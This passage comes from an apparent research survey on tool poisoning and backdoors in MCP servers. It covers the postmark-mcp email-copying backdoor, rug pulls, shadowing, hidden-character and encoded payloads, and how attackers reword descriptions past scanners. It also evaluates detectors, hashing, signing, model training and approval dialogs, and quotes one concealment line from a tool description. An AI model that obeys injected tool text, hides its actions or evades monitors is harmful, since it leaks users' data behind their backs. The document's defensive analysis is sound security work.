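The gap between 5.5% and zero may therefore come largely from differences in what each scanner counts as poisoning. At least six of the 125 harmless descriptions that Shaikh and Montaruli collected, or about 5%, refer the model to another tool. A scanner that counted these references as poisoning would report a rate close to 5.5% without finding any attacks. The surveys also covered different servers at different times, so nobody can tell from these figures whether poisoning has become rarer.

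### Counts of open servers and risky tools

Other large surveys measure exposure. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found 28,715 candidate servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They sent each candidate MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that returned a valid response. Two researchers then reviewed a random sample of 100 and found that one was not a real MCP server.

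Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard by which a user grants an application limited access to an account. *Exposed by Design* (2026) summarises the survey as finding that most servers lack OAuth credentials. This is true, but readers could easily take it to mean that most of the servers are open to everyone.

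Zhou and colleagues studied outsiders who reach tools or accounts without permission. They assumed that the server itself is honest and did not look for poisoned text. They found more than 5,000 of one company's customer records open to anyone who connected, but most of the unauthenticated servers they sampled were test or demonstration systems that seemed to hold nothing sensitive. An attacker could use an open server for injection if it lets strangers write records that an agent later reads, but the survey doesn't measure how many servers allow this.

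Researchers have also counted servers by what their tools can do. In *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), 370 of 1,360 servers (27.2%) had at least one tool that could form part of an attack by bringing in outside content, reading private data or sending data out. Only two servers had all three abilities. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports a similar analysis by the company Noma Security, in which half of the servers that could communicate externally could also take in untrusted content and read sensitive data. These abilities determine how much damage an injected instruction could do, but they are also ordinary functions of useful software, such as a legitimate mail server.

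### The backdoor in postmark-mcp

The best-known malicious MCP server, `postmark-mcp`, stole emails through its code rather than by deceiving a model. The package let agents send email, and Navarro (2026) calls it the first confirmed malicious MCP server found in the wild. Its publisher released 15 clean versions on npm, then added one line of code to version 1.0.16 in September 2025. That line sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an attacker's address.

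Suppose a user asked an agent to email a contract to a customer. The model would call the mail tool with the right address and text, the host would pass the call on, and the server's code would then add the extra recipient. Even a model that could recognise every poisoned description would make the same call, because the call itself is correct.

In Invariant Labs' staged attack on a mail tool, the model wrote the wrong address into the call, where an attentive user could have seen it. With `postmark-mcp`, an approval dialog would have shown only the intended recipient. mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026* therefore places the `postmark-mcp` case under supply-chain attacks in OWASP's MCP list and lists tool poisoning separately.

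Navarro's figure of 300 affected organisations is an estimate, not a count of confirmed victims. The claim that the server stole thousands of emails a day presumably depends on similar assumptions.

The case also suggests why poisoned descriptions might be rare. Someone who runs a mail server already receives the mail and can copy it reliably with one line of code. A poisoned description is useful when the attacker wants something the server can't reach, such as a file on the user's machine or an account connected through another server, and it works only if the model complies.

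### Incidents that reports merge

Threat catalogues often put backdoors, laboratory attacks and software flaws under one heading. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 types of threat to MCP systems and includes a type if anyone has carried it out, "either in controlled laboratory conditions or in production environments". The rule is reasonable for a checklist, but it makes the list unsuitable as a record of incidents.

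They cite two "real-world incidents" as proof that attackers have already exploited the text that models read. In one, attackers supposedly placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories, and an agent then leaked data from private ones. This appears to be Invariant Labs' demonstration, in which researchers played the attacker and planted a GitHub issue. The other is CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in the connecting program `mcp-remote` that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer by sending a specially constructed web address during login. The flaw was serious, but it was in the program's code, and exploiting it did not require misleading a model.

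The paper also cites "community-reported" cases of poisoned descriptions in two registries, Smithery and Glama. These reports are its closest evidence of tool poisoning in the wild, but it doesn't name a server, describe a victim or say who verified the reports.

There is firmer evidence outside MCP that attackers write instructions for models. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and confirmed by human review that 76 (1.9%) contained malicious instructions to agents. Help Net Security describes an attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant, through a malicious pull request containing instructions for it to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. The harmful part was text in both cases, but it came in a skill or a pull request rather than an MCP tool description.

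None of these sources documents a published MCP server whose description led an agent to harm a real user. OX's flagged servers may include such servers, but Infosecurity Magazine's article doesn't describe any individual cases.

### From a flag to a victim

Snyk's scan gave 534 skills (13.4%) at least one critical flag, about seven times as many as reviewers confirmed as malicious.

Even a person who reads the text may be unable to tell what its author intended. SecurityBrief US quotes Shachar Gritzman, a researcher at the security company Island, as saying "Do NOT mention the log. Completely invisible." In a tool description, such a line could hide a theft or keep a harmless debugging log out of the conversation. For a small local server, reading the code may show which. But Island also found 32 servers with code that fetched remote content and passed it on for execution, and a scan of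 those servers can't determine what will eventually run.

The choice of denominator can change a result as much as the detection method can. In *My Credentials, Please* (2026), automated analysis flagged 2,818 servers for potential vulnerabilities. The paper reports this as 13.4% of the 21,097 servers in its catalogue, but the analysis returned results for only 4,292 of them, and it flagged 66% of that smaller group.

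Counts of published servers also don't show how many are used. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. Many servers don't start. In *My Credentials, Please*, 86.3% of local servers written in Python started, compared with 23.5% of those in Go and 11.9% of those in Rust. The median server in Kraishan's census had one GitHub star, a mark of approval from other users, and 7,156 had none. Surveys count a poisoned server that nobody runs the same as a popular one that could reach thousands of people.

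After installation, an attack still requires the host to load the description, the user to make a request that triggers it, and the model to comply. In the experiments, compliance rates ranged from below 1% to about 50% depending on the model, so the same server could be far more dangerous to some users than to others.

Incident reports may also undercount attacks, because a successful attack can go unnoticed. The agent completes the task and gives a correct answer, and the mail or file service's records show an authorised user taking a permitted action. Tracing the theft to a sentence in a tool description would require a record of what was in the model's context at the time. The operator of a remote server can also restore the harmless description after the theft, whereas a backdoor in a public package remains there for others to find. The lack of confirmed victims could therefore mean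 that there have been few attacks or many undetected ones.

### Malicious from the first version

A client can catch a rug pull by comparing each description with the version the user approved. But OX found that 82% of malicious servers were already malicious when first observed, so this check would usually record malicious text as the approved version and raise no alarm unless the attacker later changed it. At most 18% of the servers could have triggered an alarm, and only if the publisher changed the description and not just the code.

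The first version OX observed may not have been the first one published. Its study began in July 2026, so a server that turned malicious that spring could count as malicious from the start, and the true share may be lower than 82%.

The percentage also counts servers, not their users. A server that is malicious from its first release has to attract users with the harmful code already in place, while `postmark-mcp` had 15 clean versions to attract them before the backdoor was added. Hosts that always fetch the newest version, a common setting according to Li and Gao, would have picked up the backdoor without any action by the user. Similarly, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned existing skills and later added code that steals credentials, and that one family of malicious skills reached 1.7 million downloads. Servers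 and skills that turn malicious after release could therefore be a minority of the malicious ones and still cause much of the harm.

Harmless changes would also often set off an alarm. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry and found that 51.1% had changed their general description, packages or remote address. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared. Among the changed servers, 370 (4.2% of all 8,900) kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan assumes most of them did so for routine reasons. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so these figures don't measure how often the text that reaches the model changes.

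Some changes to tool descriptions come from a new owner. Li and Gao found 212 listed servers whose GitHub account name had become available for anyone to register, and 304 more that depended on a redirect an attacker could take over in the same way. A separate OX study of 15,465 servers found no vetting by the marketplaces, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). It also found that more than 2% of 5,095 host names no longer led anywhere, and that some were for sale. Whoever buys such a name can answer the next request for a tool list. A client that had stored the old descriptions could detect the change, but a user who installed the server after the sale would see only the buyer's version.

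## Tests of defences

A host that passes a server's text to a model usually relies on the descriptions being harmless and staying as the user approved them, on the model giving them no more authority than they deserve, and on somebody noticing a harmful call in time. Most defences replace one of these assumptions with a check or a restriction and leave the others unchanged.

*MCP-DPT* (2026) compares 13 defences with 49 attacks on MCP systems and lists 11 of the defences as at least partly covering tool poisoning. The comparison is based on each defence's capabilities. Tests of how well such defences work have had much less encouraging results.

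### Scanning descriptions before the model reads them

Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that inspects descriptions when a server registers its tools. It flags a description that contains an instruction (a command verb followed by a tool name or web address), text in a common encoding such as Base64, or more than 500 characters. It matches fixed patterns without a language model and adds almost no delay. They ran it on the 95 descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and the 125 harmless descriptions they had collected.

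| Rule | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

Every correct detection came from the instruction rule. The encoding rule never flagged an attack because the encoded scenarios used ROT13, a simple letter substitution that the rule didn't cover.

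The scanner missed the other 25 scenarios. Some put the attack outside the description, such as in a tool result. Others phrased it as a policy, built it around a file path, hid it in invisible characters or wrote it in another language. Demands in Chinese or German for a "compliance" step were among the most effective attacks in the same researchers' experiment, so the low detection rate doesn't mean the missed attacks were all weak. The scanner's source code is also public, so an attacker can reword a description until it passes.

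The scanner's main drawback is false alarms. Suppose 1 description in 100 were poisoned and the scanner's rates held for individual descriptions. Among 10,000 descriptions, it would flag about 44 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 713 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 6% of the alarms would be real. If 1 description in 1,000 were poisoned, only about 0.6% would be real. The detection rate for a single description could also be lower than 44.4%, because the researchers counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions, and scenarios averaged about two descriptions each.

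King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner from Cisco in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They altered the code of 31 real MCP servers by hand to make 82 malicious variants, then ran agents with both the altered and unaltered servers. The scanner flagged the tool list in 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and in 16.3% of the 1,140 other sessions. Its alarms therefore gave practically no information about whether an attack had taken effect.

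King and colleagues give two reasons why the scanner missed attacks. Its rules look for fixed phrases from published attacks, and the researchers had reworded those phrases. More fundamentally, 52 of the 82 variants changed only what the server did and left its tool list byte-for-byte identical to the original. A server can secretly log requests or return a malicious result even if its tool descriptions contain nothing suspicious, so better rules for scanning descriptions wouldn't detect these attacks.

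The test was somewhat unfair to the scanner. The 1,140 other sessions include some in which a malicious server was connected but its attack never took effect. If the scanner flagged a poisoned description in one of these, the researchers counted that as a false alarm, even though the scanner was right about the text. They also ran the scanner without its optional language model, which might have recognised the paraphrases. The researchers chose how to write the 52 variants, so these don't show how often real attackers leave descriptions clean.

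Dai and colleagues found that descriptions that merely praise a tool contain no instruction for a language-model filter to detect. *MCP-DPT* shows no coverage of promotional or deceptive metadata for at least 12 of its 13 defences. In the benchmark *When the Manual Lies* (2026), poisoned descriptions succeeded more than 82% of the time against most models. The paper reports that attackers could bypass simple guardrails and that some guardrails were counterproductive.

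Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, used scanning for the more modest purpose of helping honest developers find risky designs. Their checks look for descriptions that set policy, recipient fields that accept any address, missing logs and missing validation on the server. The checks reached an F1 score of 0.727 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of problems found. They could not detect private data passing from one tool to another or text in an image ending up in a tool call, because both appear only in a record of what the agent did.

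A host could also replace the server's description with one from a source it trusts. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) mentions a proposal to generate such descriptions. The attacker's wording would then never reach the model, but whoever writes the replacement has to find out what the tool actually does. A language model that relied on the server's documentation for this could accept the same false requirement.

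### Evidence from a running agent

Since a malicious server can have a clean description, King and colleagues looked for signs of an attack in what programs did on the computer. A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. The researchers ran each agent session in its own container, an isolated environment, and recorded these requests along with the tool list and transcript. Their full collection has 4,047 sessions, about half of which involve MCP servers and the rest other routes, such as poisoned files and web pages.

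They then trained or prompted several detectors to tell attack sessions from others. The table gives the detectors' results on the same MCP sessions that the Cisco scanner checked.

| Detector | Evidence | Attack sessions detected | Other sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | Tool list | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| XGBoost, a conventional classifier | Kernel records, tool list and transcript | 92.2% | 3.8% |
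| Qwen3-80B as a judge, with examples | Kernel records, tool list and transcript | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | Kernel records | 98.1% | 2.6% |

Unlike Cisco's scanner, these detectors were trained on examples of the same kinds of attack. The researchers therefore also tested them on attack families withheld from the training data, one family at a time. The score was the probability that a detector would rate a random attack session higher than a random non-attack session, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.922 on the withheld families, and XGBoost scored 0.850.

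Part of Llama's score depended on details that may not appear in real attacks. When the researchers replaced most network addresses and temporary file names with placeholders and retrained the model, its score fell to 0.759. For safety, their simulated attacks sent stolen data to addresses reserved for documentation, which a real attacker couldn't use. A detector that had learned to recognise those addresses would score higher on this collection than on real attacks.

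The most useful kind of evidence depended on the attack. When a server quietly copied secrets into a log, detectors that saw only the tool list and transcript averaged 0.586, barely better than guessing, while those with kernel records averaged 0.976. When the attack was instructions in a tool's metadata, detectors averaged 0.783 with the tool list and transcript, 0.756 with kernel records, and 0.902 with both. Poisoned descriptions therefore leave traces in both text and behaviour. These averages come from tests with familiar attacks.

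Kernel records are useful only with a detector suited to agents. Falco, a widely used security tool with rules written for servers, raised an alarm in every session, malicious or not. Its default rules treat opening a command shell or writing a hidden file as suspicious, but coding agents routinely do such things.

A more basic limit is that the method judges a session after it has ended, so it can reveal a theft but can't prevent it. It also covers only programs that run inside the container. King and colleagues exclude agents built into desktop applications and code editors, where Invariant Labs first demonstrated tool poisoning. If the poisoned adder runs on a remote machine, the defender can't see what it does there. And when a description redirects an email through an honest mail tool, the kernel records probably look much like those for any other email.

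MindGuard, by some of the researchers behind MCPTox, uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one, to trace a tool call back to the metadata that influenced it. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 94% to 99%. As the scanner example shows, precision depends on how common attacks are in the test, so it would be lower where nearly all descriptions are harmless. MindGuard also needs access to the model's internal values, which developers don't have when they use a closed model through a company's interface.

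### Holding a server to what the user approved

A host can check whether a tool's description has changed. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend storing a hash of each tool's description and input schema when the server first supplies them. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the hash. When the host next fetches the tool list, it computes the hashes again and blocks any tool whose hash has changed until the user approves the new version. Hashing the schema matters because, as Kosman showed, an argument's name alone can carry the attack.

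Checking tool descriptions for changes would have stopped the rug pull in the WhatsApp demonstration, and it takes almost no computing time. All 12 frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study request the tool list at most once per session, so a single comparison at the start would be enough. However, users would have to review harmless corrections as well as malicious changes. A host could make this easier by showing exactly which words changed.

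A hash shows that a description has changed but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) in 2025 to add this information. The tool's publisher signs each version of the definition with a secret key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. ETDI also uses OAuth and explicit policies to limit what a tool may do. It addresses rug pulls and tool squatting, in which an attacker offers a tool under a name that users will mistake for a trusted one. If a stranger bought the expired host name of an abandoned server, the client could reject the stranger's new descriptions because they would lack the original publisher's signature.

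Neither hashing nor signing a tool description helps if the first version is malicious, as it was for most of the malicious servers OX Security found. The hash would match, and a valid signature would prove only that the attacker had written the description. A publisher who turns malicious can also sign the new version, and the user then has to notice the problem.

Pinning a tool's description does not prevent changes to the code behind it, either. Every hash would have matched in King and colleagues' 52 variants with unchanged tool lists, and in the backdoored `postmark-mcp`. To catch such changes, the client would have to pin or verify the server's whole package. This is possible for software on the user's machine, but a remote server's operator can change the code without the client detecting it.

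Tools on websites are harder to pin because they can change while the agent is working. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) describes a race in which a third party replaces a legitimate tool after the agent has decided to use it but before the call, so the agent sends its data to the replacement. The paper recommends giving each tool a permanent internal identifier and having any change to a tool's metadata cancel existing plans or trigger a new check. In a small test of simple defences, those that worked against one of the two main categories of attack did not work against the other. For instance, guarding against replacement does not stop an agent from choosing a tool that was malicious when the page loaded.

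### Training models to weigh their sources

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source instead of filtering text. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI created training examples in which several roles gave instructions. The model learned to follow all the instructions if they agreed, and to answer as though the lower-ranked one were absent if they conflicted. The researchers treated any instruction in a tool's output as one to ignore. After this training, GPT-3.5 was more resistant to several kinds of attack, including some that the examples had not covered, but it also refused some harmless requests.

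Those refusals may reflect the shortcut that Wang and colleagues later demonstrated, in which a model trained on such data rejects suspicious sentences whichever role they come from. OpenAI designed IH-Challenge, a training set from March 2026, to avoid this. Its tasks are simple enough for a short program to grade, and a model can't earn a good score just by refusing. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, its automated attacker.

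SecAlign, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta published in 2024, trains a model on pairs of answers to a user's request that comes with data containing an injected instruction. Training makes the answer that carries out the request more likely and the answer that obeys the injection less likely. Its successor, Meta SecAlign, is an open model with a separate role for untrusted data, so an application can mark which parts of its input the model should never obey.

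Both approaches performed well against fixed attacks, but attackers who adapted to them were far more successful. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked 12 defences, including Meta SecAlign, and adjusted their methods to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original publications had mostly reported success rates near zero. The newest commercial models have had further training since then, but their low attack success rates come largely from tests using attacks written in advance.

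Defences against tool poisoning also depend on where the host puts the tool description. If a host gives the adder's description to Meta SecAlign as untrusted data, the model should ignore the demand for a private file, but also any honest directions for using the tool. If the host puts the description among the developer's instructions, training in the instruction hierarchy encourages the model to obey it. That may be why GPT-5 obeyed descriptions far more often than a message presented as the user's in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

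Better training may therefore protect one channel but not the other. It could help to give tool descriptions their own message role and train the model on examples that distinguish instructions for using a tool from demands that go beyond its use. The model would still have to decide whether a given demand is necessary.

### Restricting what a misled model can do

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and other researchers published in 2025, starts from the assumption that injected text will sometimes deceive a model. It separates planning from reading untrusted data. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the colleague named in some meeting notes. CaMeL would handle this request in four steps:

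1. A planning model reads the user's request and the list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the colleague's address and sends the report.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and returns only an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a security policy, for example one on whether a confidential report may go to an address taken from the notes.

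CaMeL completes its plan before any model reads the notes, so instructions hidden in them can't add a step. They can still make the second model return a false address, which is why CaMeL needs the labels and the policy. In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the users' tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some tasks are hard to plan in advance because the next step depends on what the agent finds. Someone also has to write the policies, and a strict policy will interrupt legitimate work.

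CaMeL offers much less protection against poisoned descriptions. The planning model normally has to read a tool's description to choose the tool and fill in its arguments, so a poisoned adder can influence the plan from the start. The planner might write a program that opens the private file and passes its contents to the adder along with 17 and 25. Keeping the planner away from tool results would not prevent this, because the attack is in the description.

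A policy against sending private files to outside servers could still prevent the theft. The software records that the third argument came from a private file, so the policy would block the call. Without that policy, the software would run the malicious plan as written.

Shadowing creates a worse problem. If the adder's description says that every email must go to a certain address, the planner may copy that address into its program. CaMeL trusts text the planner wrote because the planner is supposed to have seen only trusted material. A policy that allows emails only to trusted addresses could therefore let the attacker's address through. This conclusion follows from CaMeL's design, not from a published attack on it. Possible remedies are to label as untrusted everything that could have come from a third-party description, or to show the planner only reviewed descriptions.

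Several newer systems apply similar restrictions at other points. King and colleagues describe FlowGuard, which enforces rules on how information flows between tool calls, and AgentBound, which gives tools only the access that a policy grants them. ActPlane enforces such rules in the operating system. If the tools run on the same machine, a rule there can keep a private key from leaving it, however convincing the tool description was. King and colleagues compare these systems by what they observe and control, so the comparison does not show whether they complete more tasks than CaMeL. Shaikh and Montaruli also discuss ChainCaps, a 2026 design in which an agent's permissions can only shrink as it chains tools together, but note that nobody has adapted it specifically for MCP.

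Honest server developers can also limit the damage. Hao and Tan hardened servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency, adding measures such as lists of approved recipients and checks on sensitive arguments. In one traced case, text in an image had supplied the attacker's destination for a message, which the original server accepted and the hardened one blocked. The number of problems their checks found fell from 27 to 16, and a risk score they designed fell from 15.31 to 6.09. These figures measure how well the servers follow the researchers' recommendations, not how many fewer attacks would succeed.

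A list of approved recipients on a non-malicious mail server works whether the misleading text came from a tool description, a web page or an image. It would have blocked the redirected emails in Invariant Labs' demonstration. However, the user must approve every new correspondent, and the list offers no protection against the attacker's own server, which the attacker has no reason to restrict.

### Asking the user

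When no automatic rule can decide, a host can ask a person. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility argument doesn't rule this out, but the answer helps only if the person knows something the agent doesn't. Users can judge different things when they install a server, read a description or approve a call.

*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) describes a study in which 20 people, 18 of them already somewhat familiar with MCP, chose servers for a trip-planning agent from a mock marketplace of 13. The marketplace gave detailed descriptions, source code and set-up instructions, but the researchers did not tell participants that some of the servers were malicious. Participants reportedly struggled to identify the malicious servers and often installed them unknowingly. The sample is small, and people may take more care with their own computers than in a study. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile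 with the framework vendors' argument that whoever installs a server has made an informed decision to trust it.

A user who can read a whole description has a better chance of noticing an attack, at least if the attack is blunt. In Dai and colleagues' tests, Cline's approval dialog showed the description along with the names of the server and the tool. Their participants were most suspicious of the openly marked instructions, followed by descriptions from ToolHijacker, an earlier attack that adds a sentence telling the agent always to choose the attacker's tool. Unlike the optimised descriptions, both address the agent directly, which looks odd in a text about what a tool does. The participants had also been asked to look for suspicious text, unlike someone using a tool for an ordinary task.

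A shortened description gives the user even less information. The opening words, "Add two numbers", are true of both the honest and the poisoned adder, and an attacker can put the harmful part after the point where the host cuts off the text. Showing the complete description doesn't fully solve this, because the user may still approve text containing characters that a model reads but a screen doesn't display. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* examines such characters and calls the difference between what the model reads and what the user sees an "approval-view fidelity gap". Hidden characters never worked in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, which used a different kind. A host can close the gap by removing hidden characters or making them visible.

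When a call needs approval, the user can compare it with the original request and spot a wrong recipient or an unexpected file, provided the dialog shows every argument in full. Judging whether the tool needs a requested value is harder. A dialog that also named the tool description that prompted the call would give the user a reason to be suspicious, but the host would need something like MindGuard to identify that description.

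Huang and colleagues compared the information that seven clients gave users in November 2025. They tested each client with four poisoned tools, designed to read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a remote script. Of the 28 combinations, they rated 16 safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Cursor accounted for four of the unsafe results and Cline for the fifth. When a server registered its tools, five clients did not check the descriptions and the other two checked them only partially.

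The researchers rated only Cline's display of arguments as high, although it too made users scroll sideways to read long values. In the deceptive link test, the client Continue created the link but showed its real destination when the user hovered over it. Many of the results were safe mainly because the model refused to read the file or download the script, so the user never had to make a decision.

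Huang and colleagues attribute part of the danger to approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them. This is plausible for someone who approves dozens of calls a day, but they assumed it rather than measured it. Neither their tests nor the two user studies show how often people reject a poisoned call during ordinary work. Hosts can send fewer requests by asking only about actions that are hard to undo or that send data out, though they can't rely on an unknown server's annotations to identify those actions.

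Sometimes neither the host nor the server asks the user for approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) points out that earlier research had called human control desirable without checking whether applications provide it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined approval for tools that delete or destroy data, in servers' source code and in running hosts. Some servers in its sample had destructive tools that "fail open", meaning they run even when the confirmation step is unavailable. If the host relies on such a server to ask for confirmation, the agent can delete the user's data without the user seeing a dialog.
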